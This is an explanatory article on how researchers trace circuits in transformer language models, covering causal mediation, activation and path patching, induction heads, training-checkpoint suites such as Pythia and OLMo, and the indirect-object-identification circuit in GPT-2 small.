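# Tracing how circuits form in language models with causal mediation, activation patching and path patching

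## Transformers, circuits and training checkpoints

A circuit is a small set of components and connections in a neural network that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on one task. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared to turning a compiled program back into readable source code in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers usually look for circuits in fully trained language models. They replace part of the model's internal computation and measure how the output changes. This is called activation patching, or path patching when the change can travel only along chosen connections. Both techniques draw on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

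A new language model has no circuits because its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, are random. At each training step, the model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text at every point in a batch of documents. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the text that actually came next. An optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Circuit formation is the process by which many thousands of these shifts produce a circuit, and it includes later changes to the circuit's parts. Researchers study it either by applying tools built for finished models to partly trained ones or by intervening in training itself.

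### One sentence through a transformer

The models studied are almost all decoder-only transformers, which predict text from left to right. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model first splits it into tokens, the units of text it works with, which here are thirteen words and a comma. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in a small model and several thousand in a larger one.

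From there on, each of the fourteen positions has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. What a component in layer 2 adds is still there in layer 10 unless something in between has cancelled it, so a component in layer 10 can use it directly, without going through layers 3 to 9. Most connections in a circuit are of this kind.

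A layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and several of them work side by side in each layer. Consider a head acting at position 14, the final "to". It multiplies the vector there by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at positions 1 to 14 by another to get fourteen keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A third matrix produces a value from each position's vector. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position 14. In symbols, the output at position i is

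W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. If the query at "to" matches the key at "Mary" much better than it matches the rest, the head carries mostly information about Mary to the end of the sentence. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that two separable operations are at work here: queries and keys fix where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices fix what the head copies. Training could in principle change one and leave the other alone.

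The other type of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which passes the vector at each position through a layer of neurons, independently of the other positions. Elhage and colleagues left these blocks out of the small models they analyzed and reported much less success in understanding MLP blocks. This is probably one reason published circuits consist largely of attention heads.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at position 14 into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the research that follows uses the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of p(Mary)/p(John). It measures how probable the two names are relative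 to each other, regardless of the probability the model gives to other tokens such as "the" or "him".

### The name task, and what counts as a circuit

The sentence about the drink is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Each sentence introduces two names and repeats one as the giver, and the model should finish with the other. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 (odds of about 35 to 1). Its average probability for the right name was only 49%, since much of the rest went to words that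 were neither name.

To identify which parts of the model do this, Wang and colleagues treated the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also required it to be the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on the task. Their test of faithfulness uses the sentence above as the clean prompt and a corrupted prompt with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer. They run the model on the clean prompt but feed every edge outside the proposed circuit with activations (the values that components compute on a given input) from the corrupted one. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. In practice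 they accepted the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the edges.

The circuit a researcher finds depends on the task, the corrupted prompt, the threshold, and which components count as nodes. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and found a circuit of 26 heads. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, however, the model could no longer do the task. Their circuit therefore describes how attention heads move names, assuming the MLP blocks are intact.

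An algorithm such as "discard the repeated name" is distinct from the heads that carry it out. The transformer architecture doesn't assign any step of the algorithm to a particular head, and the heads within a layer start out interchangeable. Two models, or one model at two points in its training, could therefore follow the same algorithm with quite different heads.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

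The best-known case of circuit formation involves induction heads. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only models and showed that the mechanism takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also contains the information that A came before it. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second A, its query matches the key of the position after the first A, and it copies the token at that position, which is B. Because the induction head needs the earlier head's output, a one-layer model cannot implement this mechanism.

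Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour instead of their weights. They give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, on the second pass, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Researchers can compute a prefix-matching score for any head in any model, even a partly trained one, and Olsson and colleagues did so throughout the training of several dozen transformers.

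In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as measured by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, which grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural; a gap of 0.4 nats means that the 500th token gets about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th, on a geometric average.) The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, the only place where the curve was not convex. One-layer models had no induction heads and no bump. Predictions of individual words changed as expected. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models got better at predicting the later syllables of "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, and worse at predicting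 the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley".

The two changes coincide strikingly in time, but Olsson and colleagues listed reasons for caution. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model. More seriously, both changes might follow from a third, such as the model first becoming able to chain components across layers. They also had two kinds of evidence beyond timing. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of the gain from context, which is good evidence about what the heads do once they exist. They also altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which builds in the first step of the mechanism. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This experiment tests formation, but only bluntly, because it changes every head in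 the network from the start of training. For large models the evidence remained correlational. The timing has held up in a different family of models, where Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models they examined.

### Checkpoints and the public suites

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Once loaded, it runs like a finished model, so every technique for finding circuits applies to it unchanged. Developers routinely save checkpoints but seldom release them, so research on circuit formation depends on a few groups that publish theirs.

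Most of this work uses Pythia, a suite of models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and a second set on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step after that. A thousand steps is 2.1 billion tokens, so the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, a range that includes only one checkpoint.

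Pythia also controls for training data. All the models in a set were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small model and a large one cannot come from the data. Biderman and colleagues also published a tool that rebuilds the exact batch used at each step, which lets a researcher look up the text used between two checkpoints. Researchers can also resume training from a checkpoint with altered data. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and this reduced measured gender bias. More recently, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) resumed training of the 160-million-parameter model from step 50,000 with an invented system of categories mixed into the original data, to observe how the model learned it.

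In GPT-2, the input to each layer's MLP block includes the output of that layer's attention heads. Pythia computes the heads and the MLP block in parallel from the same input, so no head can feed the MLP block in its own layer. A circuit found in one family may therefore have edges with no counterpart in the other.

The original suite has a single run for each model size, so researchers can't tell how much of what they see is an accident of that run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They changed the random seed, which sets both the initial weights and the way documents are shuffled into batches, and released about 7,000 further checkpoints. The runs broadly agreed. Performance began to improve at around step 1,000 whatever the seed, and only two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were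 outliers, with spikes in their loss. The runs agreed less on individual answers to the same multiple-choice questions, ending at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with similar scores can evidently differ in how they arrive at them, although van der Wal and colleagues compared outputs and internal representations and did not search for circuits.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the main alternative to Pythia. The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and tools for inspecting the data used at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended the family to 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released checkpoints from every stage of development, including the later training that turns a text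 predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The OLMo models are far more capable than Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. But they are less convenient for comparing models of different sizes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how output weights develop, still used Pythia as its controlled family and OLMo 2 to check whether the findings carried over.

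Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to try to do for newer models what Pythia did in 2023. It has five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a total of 1,707 checkpoints. But only 20% of its layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward through the text, so methods that trace circuits from head to head will need some adaptation to cover the whole model.

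### When, what and why

The easiest thing to find out from a suite of checkpoints is when a circuit appears. A researcher repeats the same search at each checkpoint and notes the first one where it succeeds, which dates the circuit's appearance to within the spacing of the checkpoints.

Checking whether the circuit then stays the same requires a different comparison. A model may keep answering "Mary", without any change in the logit difference, even though different heads now produce the answer or the model uses a different algorithm. Researchers have to identify the components at successive checkpoints, determine what each one does, and check separately whether the components have changed and whether the algorithm has.

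It is harder to determine what caused the circuit to form, and denser checkpoints alone are not enough. Two changes that occur within the same thousand training steps may both result from something else, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged about their own finding. To test for a cause, an experimenter must alter the training run (its data, its architecture, or the activations of chosen components while the rest of the model learns) and see whether the circuit still forms.

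## How activation patching measures what one component does

To compare a circuit at two checkpoints, researchers first need to measure what a single component does at one of them. Most use activation patching, whose logic is easiest to follow in a medical case of the kind for which statisticians developed causal mediation analysis.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used this case to separate the two ways the drug can change a patient's health, directly and through the aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable that the cause changes and that then changes the outcome.

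Let x be 1 if the patient gets the drug and 0 if not. M(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient then takes, and Y(x, m) is the patient's health with treatment x and aspirin m. Pearl's three effects are:

- Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Give the drug and let everything else follow.
- Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). Give the drug, but hold the aspirin at the amount this patient would have taken without it.
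- Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Withhold the drug, but give the aspirin this patient would have taken with it.

"Natural" means that the aspirin stays at the level this patient would have reached, not at a dose the experimenter picks. Averaging over patients gives the effects for a population.

The quantity Y(0, M(1)) is hard to measure in people. To learn how much aspirin a patient takes when treated, a doctor has to treat that patient, and then nobody can observe the same patient untreated. Pearl therefore had to work out the assumptions under which data from different patients could be used instead. Neural networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can run the same sentence as often as necessary, save any internal value from one run and write it into another.

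The direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect in a nonlinear model such as a transformer. Pearl described a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, but the treated patient still recovers. The two effects do sum to the total in a linear model, where the outcome is a weighted sum of the treatment and the mediator.

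### Neurons and heads as mediators of gender bias

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the parts of a language model as mediators between its input and output. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured gender bias as the ratio y = p(he)/p(she). For this prompt, the ratio was 3.1%/22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 31.5%/2.4%, or about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of this intervention was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

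To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They repeated this over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112.3. Changing about 4% of the neurons together was enough to match it, and more than half of those neurons were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it. But when Vig and colleagues changed the neurons independently and summed the effects, they got only 4.0. Most of the total effect therefore came from neurons acting in combination, so ranking neurons individually could not have accounted for it.

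The attention-head experiments used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weights, not its output. Changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the ten may have matched the total partly because the search left out heads with the opposite effect.

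The heads' effects were also much closer to additive than the neurons' effects. The sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. Vig and colleagues called this surprising for such a nonlinear model. It probably happened because their prompts differed by a single pronoun.

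### Three passes and a recovery score

Activation patching carries out the same calculation under different names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. With the name task and the logit difference for "Mary" over "John", they go as follows (the numbers are invented):

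1. Clean pass. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and save the activations. The logit difference is +3, in favour of "Mary".
2. Corrupted pass. Run it on the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. The logit difference is −3, in favour of "John".
3. Patched pass. Run the corrupted sentence again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the output saved from the clean pass. Everything after that point runs normally. The logit difference is now +1.5.

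The recovery score compares the change the patch made with the largest change it could be expected to make:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside this range, and a head that pushes towards the wrong name gets a negative score. In Pearl's terms, the numerator is the head's natural indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as the reference, and the denominator is the total effect. Scoring every head in GPT-2 small means repeating the third pass 144 times for each pair of prompts, once per head.

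The scores on such a map can overlap, so they cannot be read as shares of a whole. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, described an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when both words are present there. Patching in the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer, because that value already reflects what the head copied. Patching the entire residual stream after any layer, at every position, always gives a recovery of exactly 1. A high score therefore locates a place the relevant information passes through, which may be well downstream of where the model computed it.

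A patch can also get a middling score by damaging the model. The corrupted model strongly prefers "John", and Heimersheim and Nanda warned that a patch that indiscriminately disrupts the model will weaken that preference. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference would bring the logit difference to 0 and give a recovery of 0.5. They recommended looking at the two answers separately as well as at the difference. They still trusted the logit difference more than other measures because components add to logits directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

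Every score depends on the pair of prompts. Both sentences about the drink contain the same two names in the same places, so a component that only establishes that a name should come next has the same activation in both and scores zero. Replacing the giver with a third person, "Alice", would instead test which components depend on a name being repeated at all. Heimersheim and Nanda advised using such narrow changes to explore a model and broader ones to confirm a circuit.

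### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

The three passes above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, where they put a corrupted activation into a clean run and measure how much performance drops. The two methods aren't symmetric, and a model with one component is enough to show this.

Let the input x go from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). The component copies it, so m = x, and the output is

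Y = x + m + xm

The first term represents the route around the component. This route always exists in a transformer because the residual stream carries earlier information past every head and MLP block. The second term represents the route through the component, and the product represents any later step that combines the two nonlinearly.

Y is 3 on the clean input (x = 1, m = 1) and 0 on the corrupted input (x = 0, m = 0), so the total effect is 3. Changing x to 1 while holding m at 0 gives Y = 1, a direct effect of 1. Denoising sets m to 1 while x stays at 0, which also gives Y = 1, so the component's effect is 1. Noising starts from the clean run and sets m to 0, which lowers Y from 3 to 1, so the component's effect is 2. The same component therefore accounts for one third of the total effect under denoising and two thirds under noising.

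The difference is the interaction between the two routes:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0) = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1

The product xm contributes only when both routes are clean. It stays at 0 during denoising, because x is still 0, and noising removes it entirely. The direct effect, denoising effect and interaction sum to the total, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Pearl's paper gives an equivalent rule, that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Going from 1 to 0, the indirect effect is 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is 1 − (−2) = 3. Without the product term, denoising and noising would both give 1.

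The term "natural indirect effect" is used for two different results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the noising result and calls the denoising result the "pure indirect effect", whereas Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising one. The confusion goes back to the 1990s. Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl adopted it under the name "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

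Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the right answer when the rest of the run starts from the corrupted prompt. Noising tests whether that value is necessary to keep the right answer in an otherwise clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrated the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it, so only noising identifies A. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output, but corrupting A alone doesn't change it, so only denoising identifies A. The interaction is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

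Both patterns occur in the name circuit of GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in both directions over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so no name was repeated. L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), which copies the right name to the end of the sentence, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575 units of logit difference, but its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The obvious explanation is redundancy, since other heads can supply the name in a clean run if L9H9 fails. However, a negative interaction does not prove redundancy, because three other heads with negative interactions had about the same effect whether or not the researchers first removed the main name-copying heads.

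The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but their denoising effects were close to zero. Restoring the signal that marks the repeated name presumably has little effect because the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for later heads to copy. A researcher who used only denoising with these prompts would have missed almost all of the first half of the algorithm.

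Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved what controls the size of the interaction. It equals

δ_M · H · δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the rest of the model. In the toy model all three are 1. When the prompts are nearly the same, both changes are small and the interaction nearly vanishes, which is why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects added up. On the name task, the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.92), but the correlation fell to 0.51 with three new names. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

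### What to put in place of an activation

Noising with a matched prompt is one of several forms of ablation, the removal of a component's contribution. The forms differ in what the researcher inserts.

| Replacement | What goes in | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero is not a neutral value for the model |
| Mean | The component's average over many prompts | The average may match no real input |
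| Resampled | Its value on another prompt, either random or matched | It brings in information about the other prompt |
| Noise | Its value after random noise has blurred the key words | The result depends on the strength of the noise |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for switching off a component, since nothing in training makes zero the component's default output. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers will have adapted to that vector, and setting the head's output to zero removes both the vector and whatever the head computes about the particular sentence. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the constant part and removes only what varies.

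Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguished two ways that replacing an activation can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in its training data. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component was contributing. They proposed replacing the activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average, which they found by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, so any extra damage from such a replacement must come from spoofing. On the name task, for the median component, the best constant did about a ninth of the damage done by replacing the activation with zero.

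To trace a circuit, though, the researcher wants the model to receive false information about one fact and correct information about everything else. In the sentence about the drink, that fact is who gave the drink. A value resampled from a matched prompt does this. Li and Janson object that matched prompts take ingenuity to construct, that some tasks may not allow them, and that the resampled value still contains information about the original sentence. When the question is about one fact, that remaining information is more of an advantage than a flaw.

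Even with a matched prompt, the patched run may not resemble a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), as happens when patching one neuron and leaving another, the result is (r, r). This point is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although both original points are natural activations. Patching a head has a similar effect, because its clean output is added to a residual stream that is otherwise corrupted, and perhaps no sentence would produce that sum.

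This is often harmless, since later layers may not respond to the direction in which the activation has shifted. Grant and colleagues called it pernicious when the unnatural activation triggers a pathway that is dormant on real inputs, because the patch can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test for this by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts. Researchers can then know which patches are misleading and score methods for detecting them.

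### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known use of noise is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so they didn't need a second landmark. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored one internal state at a time, at a single layer and position, and recorded how far the probability of "Seattle" rose.

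Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring only the output of MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the output of attention recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers carries them to the end of the sentence.

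This is denoising, so it shows that the restored states are sufficient in an otherwise noisy run, but not that they are necessary. The location also depends partly on the noise, since Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak in the middle MLP blocks when they substituted another real subject. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that the noise method had fallen out of favour, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still applies it, with a recovery score from 0 to 100, to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

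### What fixed weights leave out

All of these experiments keep the weights fixed. The researcher changes the input or an activation and traces the consequences through a single forward pass. Vig and colleagues came closest to studying training when they repeated their measurements on GPT-2 small with random weights. The average total effect on the profession prompts was 0.12, compared with 112.3 in the trained model. Training evidently produced the effect, but the comparison does not show which data or training steps were responsible.

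A patching score depends on the rest of the model as well as on the component. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the later layers of the toy model simply add the two routes, so that Y = x + m, and that by a later checkpoint they have also learned to multiply them. The component computes m = x at both checkpoints, but its noising effect doubles from 1 to 2 because the later layers have changed. Someone who had only the later checkpoint could not tell whether the component had recently acquired its role or had been doing the same thing since early in training.

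Mediation analysis could in principle address how the component was learned, but it would need variables that a patch at a single checkpoint doesn't change. The cause would be the training data or an earlier state of the weights, the mediator would be something that changed partway through training, and the outcome would be the circuit.

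## How path patching traces a whole circuit

When a researcher patches an attention head, the model recomputes everything after it, so the score combines the head's effects along every route to the output. A layer 3 head that writes directly to the logits could have the same score as one that acts only through a single layer 9 head. A list of high-scoring heads therefore doesn't show how they are connected.

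### Patching one connection

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted output. Hold every other head at its saved clean output, which blocks the indirect routes.
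3. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt one last time with that input written into the receiver. Let everything after the receiver run normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the one from the clean run. The drop is the effect of this connection.

In an invented example, head A comes first, then head B, then the receiver R. A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B doubles what it gets from A. R receives the sum of A's and B's outputs and passes it on unchanged. A also writes directly to the output, so the logit difference is R's output plus A's, which is 3 + 1 = 4 on the clean prompt.

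| What the researcher corrupts | R's input | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| A, everywhere | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, everywhere | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the connection A → R | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the connection B → R | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For the connection A → R, step 2 sets A to 0 and holds B at 2, so R's new input is 2 instead of 3. In step 4, A is back at 1, and the logit difference is 2 + 1 = 3. Activation patching makes A look twice as important as B, but R gets twice as much input from B as from A. A's total effect of 4 consists of 1 through its direct connection to R, 1 straight to the output, and 2 through B and then R. These parts add up exactly only because this model is linear.

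Wang and colleagues froze attention heads but let the model recompute the MLP blocks between sender and receiver, so a "direct" connection in their circuit can pass through MLPs but not through another head. They also patched a receiver's query, key and value inputs separately to distinguish effects on where a head attends from effects on what it copies.

### The name circuit, traced backwards

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 small by working backward from the output. Their clean prompts were sentences like the one that begins "When John and Mary went to the store", and their corrupted prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names.

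Wang and colleagues first took the logits as the receiver and tried every head at the final "to" as the sender. Corrupting the direct path to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (numbering starts from 0). All three attend strongly to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the model's representations of various names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name-mover heads. Corrupting the direct path from two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, raised the logit difference. These negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, which may limit the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

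Wang and colleagues next chose the name movers' queries as receivers, to find what steers these heads to "Mary" and away from "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through this route. Corrupting these four heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the second clause. S-inhibition heads mostly attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and they pass on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred.

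By patching in activations from sentences where one signal was reversed or randomised, Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each contributed:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Here each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. Reversing both signals gave a logit difference of −3.16, which is nearly the same size as the original difference but in favor of "John" instead of "Mary".

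The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. Patching their values identified four heads acting at the second "John". Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the "and" after it. An induction head would normally help predict that "and" comes next, but here its output points to the earlier name. Patching the induction heads' keys then identified two previous-token heads, which mark the "and" as following "John".

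| Head type | Number | Where it acts | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and" | Marks this position as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Finds the first "John" directly |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Finds the first "John" through the "and" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Final "to" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
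| Negative name-mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Final "to" | Mostly dormant until the name movers fail |

The counts include three weaker heads, one duplicate-token and two induction, that act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they knocked out all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads took over. This is self-repair, the tendency of other components to make up for one that a researcher has ablated. They suspected that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

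### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues assessed it on three criteria, and it did much better on some than on others.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task without the rest of the model. "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on the three-name sentences and left the MLP blocks intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A simpler version with 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three weaker heads, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore be better, even though it lacks half of the larger circuit's heads.

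The reason for including the rest is completeness. Imagine a model with two identical chains of heads, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit containing only one chain is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher knocks out that chain, the circuit fails while the model carries on. A complete circuit C should respond to damage in the same way as the full model M. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

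|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The gap was small when they chose K at random or knocked out a whole type of head. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit clearly fails this test, which means that the model has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't account for.

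The minimality test checks whether the circuit needs each head. Removing a backup head has little effect while the name movers work, so a head passes if removing it has an effect once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

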